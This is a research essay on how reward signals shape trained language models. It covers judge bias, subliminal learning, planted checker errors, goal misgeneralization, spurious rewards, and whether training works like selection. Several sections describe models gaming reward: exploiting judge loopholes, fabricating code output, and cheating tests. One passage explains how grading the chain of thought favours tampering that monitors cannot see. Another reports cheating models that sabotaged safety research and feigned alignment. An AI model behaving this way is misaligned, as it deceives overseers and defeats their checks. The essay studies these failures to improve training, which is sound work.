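*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that such differences pass into the trained model. The researchers trained the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same medical rubrics and changed only the judge. The table covers 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with answers cut off at about 1,024 tokens.

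| Judge used in training | Answers that hit the limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 4.2% | 0.266 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.3% | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.9% | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.4% | 0.317 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o mini, with a penalty for length | 0.2% | 0.314 |

Rubrics that mostly reward answers for what they include push every policy towards longer answers, but this can't explain why the policy trained with one judge produced six times as many overlong answers as the policy trained with another. GPT-OSS-120B, which had the most extreme effect, was the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study of rubric hacking. The policy it trained scored fairly well (0.322) with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so anyone testing with a generous limit could have missed the problem. The health results appear to rest on one training run per judge, so small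 differences between the scores mean little, but the differences in length are much too large to dismiss for that reason.

Supervised data can also carry a supervisor's habits. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies cases where one model writes the training data and a related model judges the students trained on it. The two can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or they can belong to the same family. In each case, judges favoured students trained on the related model's data. Those students must therefore pick up something from the data that a related judge rewards. Developers often combine supervised data with rewards. DR Tulu, for example, learned first from GPT-5's examples and then from rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote.

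Some traits pass from one model to another through data unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and wrote replies like "Purrfect!" The teacher's choice of numbers must have carried the trait in a form that no human reader would find.

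The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 class, and also in one Qwen and one Gemma model. Researchers still disagree about how general it is. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to low-rank adaptation, which trains a small correction to frozen weights. If that is right, training all the weights might not produce the effect. If it does generalise, it matters most for distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's exact choice of words, which can carry far more information than ten yes-or-no marks.

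### What training finds

A bias that no answer ever triggers can't affect the policy. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* turns this into a prediction. Its authors took 14 known tricks, such as replying with only a curly bracket or the words "Thought process:", and calculated the *exposure* of each:

exposure = answers per training step × share that use the trick × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 1% of them and fools the judge 80% of the time will fool it about twice per step, which gives the trick an exposure of about 2. The policy exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. In only 6 of those runs, the first trick exploited was also the one most likely to fool the judge. The policy did not exploit any trick with an exposure below 1.92.

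Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model used any of these tricks, so the researchers first taught the model to produce them occasionally. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, where an answer that fools the judge is often the only success in its group and so gets a large advantage.

A supervisor's preference for length or warmth is much easier for the model to discover, because nearly every group of sampled answers contains longer and shorter ones. Distillation doesn't depend on search, because the teacher's probabilities can make a token more likely even if the student has never written it. This is useful when the teacher is right, but it also lets the student learn the teacher's errors without first producing them.

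Learned reward models had the same problem before rubrics did. Egashira and colleagues credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) with scaling laws for reward hacking against such models. Gupta and Joshi cite Gao and colleagues for the finding that training eventually over-optimises a learned proxy.

### When true rewards push back

Whether anything counteracts a supervisor's bias depends on how the favoured behaviour relates to the real task. Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer. They deliberately introduced errors into the checker and trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion weights.

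| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Flips some rewards at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower learning; one model switched to Chinese |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls |
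| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The two planted words work in the same way but lead to different behavior. A policy can still do the sum correctly after opening with "Certainly!", but after writing "python" it produces code it can't run and then makes up the output.

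Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger. In the notebook group, the right answer had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one had −0.58. If "Certainly" appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2, or +0.58. If "python" appears in two wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

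A common trigger tends to cause collapse if its value is negative and to make accuracy stall if its value is positive. A rare trigger with a negative value tends to disappear, because correct rewards make it rarer before the policy can exploit it. So the fourth premise fails for rare habits that hurt performance. It is most likely to hold for habits that accompany good work, such as a confident tone, which a trainer who watches only accuracy may not notice.

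The checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed the policy's accuracy. When Egashira and colleagues let the checker accept wrong answers on only one side of the correct value, halving the range of accepted errors, the policy was less accurate than with the full range. The one-sided errors pushed it consistently towards overestimating or underestimating.

### Outcome checks have blind spots too

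Outcome checks make systematic errors too, and Gupta and Joshi collect many examples. Rule-based maths checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of notation or formatting. One checker accepted any answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more. In programming, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a fix that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

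Models can learn to exploit a checker's blind spots. On logic puzzles where the checker tested only the predicted labels, some trained models listed the labels instead of working out the rule, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Other flaws are harmless. Weak programming tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of wrongly accepted code didn't grow over 800 training steps.

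Rule-based answer checkers mostly reject good work, while language-model judges mostly accept bad work, though Gupta and Joshi list exceptions to both. Accepting bad work is usually worse, since a policy can learn to produce more of it. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Replacing an outcome check with a judge can therefore swap a mild error for a harmful one if the policy can learn to trigger the judge's mistakes.

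### Reading the criteria

Written criteria let people find mistakes before training, such as the medical pitfall in *Rubrics as Rewards* that would have rewarded leaving out a risk. But Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even when the criteria were objective and correct. The judge applied them wrongly, which a person could detect only by checking the marks as well as the rubric. Gupta and Joshi list separating a judge's errors from a rubric's omissions as an open problem.

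When checking the marks exposes a bias, the fix can be simple. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a length penalty almost eliminated overlong answers and slightly raised the score.

### Combining judges

A panel of judges cancels only the errors its members don't share. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges.

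Using a mix of judges helps a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel of 21 configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though it still did better than any single configuration. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

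Those panels only evaluated answers, whereas Liu and colleagues used pairs of judges to supply the reward during training. A model trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores got 0.307 on HealthBench, between the 0.296 and 0.338 of models trained with each judge alone. Results improved when the trainer ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed, by giving them the group's average reward and therefore zero advantage. The best version used DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini and also gave more weight to the more confident judge. It scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for training with the best single judge.

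That gain needs replication. The researchers chose the cut-off for disagreement using some of the test prompts, and small changes to it sharply affected the results. With Gemini and DeepSeek, a cut-off of 0.30 scored 0.330 on those prompts, while 0.25 and 0.35 scored 0.301 and 0.273, both worse than no cut-off. On a science test with five runs per method, the gain over the best single judge wasn't statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also warn that the filter can discard answers where one judge correctly spots a danger that the other misses. The filter also can't correct a bias both judges share, because that bias doesn't make them disagree.

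### Adding verified outcomes

A trainer can also alternate between a biased checker and a correct one. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker on every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have stalled mostly recovered. They had to use it on every second step to prevent collapse.

Even then, the policy usually kept the planted habit, because it learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which scored well with both checkers. Rewarding verified outcomes therefore protected accuracy but didn't remove the habit. This hardly matters for a word like "Certainly", but it would for flattery, which can accompany a right answer just as easily and which no answer key penalises.

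None of these remedies has been tested broadly. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, and each covered one task or a few models. In their survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Some developers deliberately give up a rich signal. Reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, the long reasoning before an answer, and a grader that read it could comment on every step. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend that automated graders not see it during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

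Developers also use a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that does not.

Suppose that honest attempts at a programming task earn 0.5 on average and that tampering with the tests earns 1. A grader reads the model's reasoning and deducts 1 whenever the model writes that it plans to tamper. Open tampering now earns 0, but tampering without mentioning it still earns 1, so training favours silent tampering. The grader misses misbehaviour that the model doesn't write down, and so does a monitor that reads the same text.

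If the grader can't see the reasoning, both kinds of tampering still earn a reward of 1, so training reinforces them. But omitting the plan from the reasoning doesn't increase the reward, so a monitor has a better chance of finding the problem, and the developers can then fix the tests. Withholding the reasoning from the grader keeps one source of evidence that training hasn't directly optimised, though it doesn't make the reward more accurate.

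A developer who leaves the chain of thought ungraded can't use feedback on its steps, even though step feedback made faulty reasoning much rarer in Uesato and colleagues' maths experiments. The developer can still grade the steps of the solution that the model shows to users.

It is uncertain how quickly grading a model's reasoning would make that reasoning unreliable as evidence. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses some training runs for recent OpenAI models in which graders had access to the chain of thought by mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Accidental access of this kind puts less pressure on the reasoning than a grader designed to reward it would.

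## Whether training on denser feedback still works like selection

A model can pick up a judge's preference for long answers because training strengthens any trait that tends to accompany a high score. Similarly, in natural selection, a gene that does nothing useful can spread because it sits next to a useful one on the same chromosome. Whether training on denser feedback still works like selection depends on what counts as selection.

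### Three tests

Natural selection requires variation that is inherited and that affects how many offspring individuals have. *The Selfish Machine* describes these conditions, from the biologist Richard Lewontin, as a bare minimum. It also presents the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which cases of natural selection range from typical to marginal. Computer viruses are a marginal case because the most infectious ones spread but often don't mutate.

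Almost any method that samples answers and rewards some of them would meet such loose conditions. Three stricter tests separate the methods better:

- *Blind variation*: new variants arise without regard to what is needed. Cold weather doesn't make a mutation for thicker fur any more likely.
- *Whole-variant ranking*: the signal only ranks complete variants. A squirrel's death in winter doesn't reveal which of its traits was at fault.
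- *Hitchhiking*: whatever accompanies success stays with it, useful or not.

Language models don't vary their answers as blindly as genes vary, because they read the question first. The first test is therefore more useful for comparing training methods if it checks whether feedback can introduce something that the model's own attempts didn't contain.

### The replicator equation

Evolutionary theory describes how a variant spreads with the *replicator equation*:

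growth of a variant's share = its share × (its fitness − the average fitness)

A policy that picks one of several fixed answers can follow the same equation. Each answer's share is then its probability, its fitness is its expected reward, and the term in brackets is its advantage.

Such a policy stores one number per answer, a *logit*, and makes the answer's probability proportional to e^logit. The *natural* policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities, not the stored numbers. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that this amounts to adding each answer's advantage, times a step size, to its logit. For a small step, the probability changes by the step size × the probability × the advantage, which is the replicator equation. *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games* (Jaćimović, 2022) proves a similar result for continuous traits, such as height,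 if they follow a bell curve.

Suppose a policy gives the three results of the notebook problem probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. Only 23 is right, so the average reward is 0.25. One step of size 0.4 has this effect:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 25% | 1 | +0.75 | +7.5 points | 32.5% |
| 28 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 | −2.5 points | 22.5% |
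| 18 | 50% | 0 | −0.25 | −5 points | 45% |

The wrong answer 18 remains twice as likely as 28, because the reward doesn't distinguish between them. An answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero, since the equation has no term for mutation.

Ordinary policy gradient differs slightly from the replicator equation. It multiplies each logit's change by the answer's own probability, as *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows, so a rare good answer spreads more slowly. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that if two options are equally good and better than the rest, the one that starts out more common keeps growing relative to the other. Under the replicator equation, their ratio would stay the same.

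GRPO is also close to selection. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model where the checker makes no errors, GRPO reduces to "pure selection", which moves probability from below-average answers to above-average ones.

### Shared weights and gradients

The replicator equation treats each answer as a separate entry in a list, but a neural network computes all its logits from the same weights. An update that makes the model more likely to write "34" after "52 − 18 =" may also make it more likely to write "44" after "62 − 18 =", if the same weights handle borrowing. Training on one problem can therefore change the model's answers to problems that were never scored. Selection has no direct counterpart, because one squirrel's survival doesn't alter the genes of squirrels in another forest.

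The other difference is that a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, as *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* points out, while gradient descent calculates a change for every weight. In a network with a billion weights, a small random change typically has about 1/30,000 of the effect of an equally large change along the gradient.

With outcome rewards, though, training is precise about the weights but crude about the behaviour, because every token still shares one verdict.

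### Traits that come along with success

To make hitchhiking easy to see, Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice science questions as one of two characters. Each question carried a label, A or B. Alice answered correctly when the label was A and refused when it was B, and Bob did the reverse. After this supervised training, the model began its answers with each name about half the time.

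The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A, rewarding only right answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge. Training had made Alice's refusals more common along with her right answers. Training on label B instead shifted the model toward answering as Bob and ruined its accuracy on label A.

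The result held with three other starting models, including one with 27 billion weights. It also held when the characters reasoned in different languages, English and Chinese, instead of having different names. The researchers deliberately tied the traits together, so the experiment shows that hitchhiking can happen in a language model but doesn't measure how common it is. They don't expect natural failures to look much like this one.

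Denser feedback probably wouldn't have prevented it. On label A, starting with "I am Alice" raises the chance of a right answer, so a reward for progress would have reinforced the name itself. The refusals never appeared on label A, so no critic could have criticized them there.

### Six training methods compared

| Method | Blind variation | Whole-variant ranking | Hitchhiking |
|---|---|---|---|
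| Rejection sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO with outcome rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes, for features more common in better answers |
| Step rewards | Yes | No: they rank steps | Mostly within steps |
| Summed rubric | Yes | Yes | Yes, for features more common in better answers |
| SDPO | Partly: it can raise tokens the model didn't write | No | Partly, along with habits from the self-teacher |
| Correction by demonstration | No | No | Yes, for everything in the demonstration |

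In *rejection sampling*, the trainer samples several answers, discards the wrong ones and uses the rest for supervised training. If the model learned the remaining answers perfectly, each answer's new probability would be its old probability times its reward, divided by the average reward. This is the replicator equation for separate generations. In the notebook example, the answer 23 would go from 25% to 100% in one round (25% × 1 / 0.25). Any odd phrasing in the right answers would also become more common.

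GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, so a phrase that is equally common in right and wrong answers gains little. Sexual reproduction has a similar effect because it shuffles genes into new combinations, so a useless gene isn't always inherited with the same useful one. Good features can also become less likely when they appear in wrong answers. *RLFR* (2025) notes that outcome rewards tend to overlook valuable reasoning in answers that end up wrong.

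Training on step rewards still works like selection, but it selects individual steps instead of whole answers. A correct multiplication can be reinforced even if the final answer is wrong, much as a breeder would make faster progress by selecting single genes instead of whole animals. A step's reward still depends partly on what follows it when the trainer adds later steps' scores to its advantage, as *DeepSeekMath* does. The policy also still has to write a good step before a score can reinforce it.

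A summed rubric carries more information than a single verdict, but training uses that information only to rank whole answers. Similarly, a breeder who chooses dogs by their total show score is still selecting whole dogs, even if the judge marked coat, gait and temperament separately. The total for the burn advice applies to every token, including those that no criterion mentions. A rubric can change which answers rank highest, but the update then works the same way as with an outcome reward.

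SDPO, the self-distillation method from Hübotter and colleagues, works less like selection because it can reinforce tokens the model never wrote, such as the "34" in the notebook example.

But SDPO can correct predictions only at points that the model's own attempts reach. If every attempt added 18 instead of subtracting it, no attempt would contain "52 − 18 =", so SDPO would have no place to make "34" more likely. It could first make the minus sign more likely, and the correct difference could follow in a later round. A solution far from the model's current attempts may therefore take several rounds to learn, even with a perfect critique. SDPO can also teach the model habits that had nothing to do with success, such as the self-teacher's lack of hesitation after it has seen a solution.

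Correction by demonstration doesn't depend on what the model would have tried. A teacher can write "52 − 18 = 34" for a model that has never subtracted anything. This isn't selection, because the training doesn't rank competing attempts. But the model copies the teacher's wording and mistakes along with the method, so the result resembles hitchhiking.

### Evolution as evidence about AI

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI system towards a goal won't reliably make it want that goal. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for *inclusive genetic fitness* (an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives) but still produced people who use contraception.

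In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares claims that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value, which he hopes is uncontroversial. He separately claims that the future would not be particularly good if an AI system's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include fitness. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes a passage in which Soares also predicts a *sharp left turn*, where an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its alignment (how well its aims match what people want) does not.

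Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects both inferences because evolution shaped human minds only indirectly, through genes. Genes build a brain that does its own learning, and most of what it learns is lost when the person dies. Even at a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one.

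Pope argues that human ability leapt when culture let people pass on some of what they learned in their lifetimes. Even if only one part in 10,000 was passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers don't delete billions of steps of learning after each small adjustment, so they can't make a comparable gain by starting to keep what was learned. Pope still thinks AI could progress very fast for other reasons, for instance if AI systems do AI research.

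He also objects to treating contraception as a case of trained humans failing in a new environment. People born today learn from today's rewards, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs than one model before and after release.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* argues that Pope goes too far in dismissing evolution as evidence altogether. Understanding what caused a past event doesn't make its history useless as evidence, and if it did, most arguments from similar cases would fail. One reply in the same debate is that the causes in evolution and AI development differ too much for such inferences, even if we compare evolution with the programmers instead of with gradient descent.

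Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose also give reasons for optimism in the essay *AI is easy to control*. Developers can read and adjust every weight in a network, which nobody can do with the connections in a brain. They argue that if an AI system had a secret plan to kill people, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the plan and reuse its circuitry for something that improves performance.

*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* compares the optimists' evidence to watching squirrels reproduce successfully and concluding that they wouldn't use birth control if they could invent it. Pope replied in the post's discussion that the optimists' argument requires only that optimisation with access to the weights controls a system better than optimisation without it, not that anyone understands the network's insides.

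The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes shares some of Pope's objections but not his optimism. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares evolution to programmers, the genome to the code they write, a lifetime of learning to training, and the adult to the trained model. He doesn't claim that this analogy makes safe AI easier to build.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes answers that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. He suspects this is because brains adjust desires with a much cruder learning rule than gradient descent. He argues that Pope and Belrose's reassurance won't apply to future systems if they learn more like brains than like today's language models.

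### Which premises depend on the signal

The human example is enough to prove that a process can reward one thing and produce a mind that wants another. This is true however much information the feedback carries, but how often it happens may depend on the feedback, because a single verdict per attempt can be consistent with more drives than comments on every step are. Humans evolved under a very narrow signal, so they are weaker evidence about training on denser feedback, provided that the extra comments distinguish between those drives.

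The squirrel example doesn't depend on how detailed the feedback is. A critic could comment on everything a squirrel does and still not learn how the squirrel would use an invention it has never encountered.

Pope's main objection also does not depend on the kind of feedback. Even if evolution had graded every action of every ancestor, genes would still have built brains that learn for themselves, and each child would still have had to start learning from scratch.

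The argument about access to the weights depends partly on the feedback. Gradient descent calculates a change for every weight whether the feedback is a verdict or a critique, but the feedback determines which behaviour those changes encourage. If a secret plan never affects the model's work, neither kind of feedback penalises it, and only competition for the same weights could remove it. If the plan does affect the work, a critic may catch traces of it that a check of the final answer would miss.

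## Whether denser feedback narrows what a model learns

A critic who catches traces of a hidden plan rules out models that a check of the final answer would accept. To predict a trained model's behaviour, one has to ask which models are left. For a given body of feedback, the *consistent set* contains every policy that would have earned full marks throughout training. Real models seldom earn full marks, but the idea helps to state the case for denser feedback:

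1. Denser feedback rules out more policies, so the consistent set is smaller.
2. The policies in a smaller set behave more alike.
3. The trained model's behaviour is therefore easier to predict.

"Predict" has at least three meanings here:

- *Across runs*: training again with different random choices produces a model that behaves in much the same way.
- *In new situations*: behaviour in training is a good guide to behaviour in situations that training didn't cover.
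- *From the text*: somebody who reads the written feedback can forecast what the model will do.

If a hundred training runs all produce the same unwanted habit, the habit is predictable from one run to the next, but it would still surprise anyone who had only read the rubric.

### Fewer policies can disagree just as much

The first premise is nearly true by definition, as long as the feedback is accurate and includes the outcome. In the ten-step problem, a single report of the first error could cut nearly ten million possible solutions to 62,500. But feedback can also rule out good policies. In a game described in *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (2023), the instructions told agents to climb down a ladder, but an agent without instructions found that it could jump straight off a cliff. Agents rewarded for following the instructions sometimes learned more slowly, even when the instructions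 were interpreted perfectly, apparently because the instructions excluded many acceptable routes.

The second premise is much weaker. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions in each of 15 situations, and training covers ten of them. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible policies. Feedback that identifies the right action in all ten training situations leaves 32 policies, which include every possible combination of actions in the other five. The feedback has cut the set to about a thousandth of its original size without narrowing the range of possible behavior in the new situations.

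Machine-learning researchers call this problem *underspecification*, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that it threatens the credibility of models across the field. More data of the same kind may not remove it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study systems that infer a reward function from data such as demonstrations or comparisons. Several reward functions often fit equally well, even with infinite data. For example, potential-based bonuses never change which policies are best, so even unlimited perfect demonstrations can't show whether the demonstrator's reward included them. They also analyse how much this ambiguity matters for different uses of the inferred reward. In this example,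 it is harmless if the system only needs a best policy for the same environment.

### Cheese in the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of the problem. They trained a virtual mouse to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese in the top right corner. When they later put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. It could still find its way through mazes, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. The result was consistent across random seeds, yet someone who knew only that the reward was for cheese would have predicted the wrong behavior.

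Step scores wouldn't have helped, because in the training mazes the path to the cheese is also the path to the corner. A mouse that seeks the cheese and one that seeks the corner make the same 40 moves, so they get the same 40 scores if a trainer awards a point for every move that shortens the path to the cheese. A rubric that checks for dead ends and wasted moves can't distinguish them either.

Varying the training levels can teach an agent to pursue the reward itself rather than its usual location. In a game similar to the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved how often agents went for it in the test, even though the only reward was still for getting the coin. The maze took more variety, and the mouse kept relying on location until the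 cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner.

Knowing the two candidate goals isn't always enough to predict behaviour either. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a mouse from this work that had trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. In some new mazes it went to the corner, and in others to the cheese. The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze's layout affects which one it follows.

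### A sentence about mazes nobody has visited

The instruction "Go to the cheese, wherever it is" distinguishes the two mice immediately because "wherever it is" covers mazes that neither has seen, whereas a score can only measure behavior that has already happened. But the instruction narrows what the model learns only if training makes the model act on it as intended.

The closest test is in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021). Agents had to pick the odd one out from a group of objects. In training, the correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agents couldn't tell from the reward which feature mattered. At test time, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture.

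Agents trained on rewards alone mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature for them to use. Other agents also learned to predict a sentence explaining the choice by one feature, such as shape. In the test, these agents chose by the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time. Nobody told them how to use the explanations, and the reward was the same for every group. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found the same pattern in agents that only watched an expert's choices.

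The content of the explanations mattered more than the amount of information. In an easier version of the task, agents also learned to reconstruct the images they saw, which provides far more information than a short sentence. They learned the task from explanations alone but not from reconstruction alone.

This supports the hope that words can settle what rewards leave ambiguous, with three reservations. The agents saw explanations throughout training, rather than one sentence at the end. Each explanation named a feature of objects in front of the agent, whereas "wherever it is" concerns mazes the mouse hasn't encountered. A program generated the explanations, so they were always correct and consistent.

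A trainer can give the sentence to a critic instead. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes a language model that receives text descriptions of the mazes and the goal that the mouse should get the cheese in other kinds of maze too. One of its replies included a warning that the mouse might learn to go to a fixed location. A critic can therefore identify the ambiguity before the mouse fails, but its scores can't favour one goal over the other until it sees runs in which the two goals differ.

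### The base model fills the gap

Among the behaviours consistent with the feedback, training produces some more often than others. The mice all chose the corner, and the agents without explanations preferred colour. In a language model, the base model's existing tendencies can determine most of what the feedback leaves open.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains part of how this works. Suppose a base model gives one right answer 20% of the time, a second right answer 5% of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 75%. Keeping only the right answers produces a policy that gives the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, the same four-to-one ratio as before. Of all the policies that are always right, this is the closest to the base model in *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Its divergence from the base model is 2 bits, compared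 with 4.3 bits for a policy that always gives the second answer, as a model copying a teacher might.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the always-right policy closest to the starting model, even without a penalty for drifting. The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies, which may not hold for a neural network. Their experiments are consistent with the result. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier skills much better than supervised training did. Across methods, the KL divergence from the base model on the new task was a good predictor of how much a model had forgotten.

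The results depended on whether the model trained on its own answers. Reinforcing right answers without penalising wrong ones gave similar results to GRPO, while a method that penalised wrong answers from another model gave similar results to supervised training.

A sparse signal may therefore sometimes be more predictable. If the trainer rewards only right answers, tone, layout and method come from the base model's habits, which developers can study in advance. A judge that grades tone and layout overrides those habits with its own preferences, which may be harder to discover. Policies trained on the same rubrics with different judges differed widely in how often their answers ran too long. Developers can predict some of a judge's mistakes, because weak and strong judges gave the various types of false credit in similar proportions, but they can't tell from this how the mistakes will affect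 a policy.

But Shenfeld and colleagues didn't compare sparse rewards with dense ones, so this extension of their result is untested. Staying close to the base model also preserves any associations the base model has between behaviors, such as the one between Alice's right answers and her refusals in the experiment with two characters.

### Random rewards that raise scores

The base model can shape the result even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

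They attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the old value, it stops a token at 90% from falling further once it reaches 72%. It never stops the token from rising, because the upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, so on average it rises. Before this training, 65% of Qwen's answers reasoned in code without running it, a habit that seems to help it reach right answers. Random rewards raised this share to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models lacked such a helpful habit and often gained nothing.

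Other researchers dispute this account, and Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. One rival explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on such rewards activates memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and reports gains in models other than Qwen. It adds that some experiments left out Qwen's usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, which can substantially lower the starting score.

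On any of these accounts, reading the feedback would not have helped predict the change. Reading the prompt may help more. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an ordinary instruction to solve a maths problem came before the random tokens.

### The same rewards with different wording

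*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) shows how much a prompt can matter when the rewards do carry information. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with tests the models could cheat. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their trainers' aims.

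The researchers then changed the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The models still learned to cheat but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. Both groups of models earned their rewards in the same way, so the policies consistent with those rewards included some that were broadly harmful and some that only cheated on tests. The prompt's wording influenced which kind training produced. One interpretation is that a model learns to be the sort of system that does forbidden things when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission.

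Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems. After training with the permissive prompt, models that cheated scored about as low on tests of broad misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. They then tried to convey the same message without changing the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents, such as news articles, explaining that cheating helps developers find flaws in their tests.

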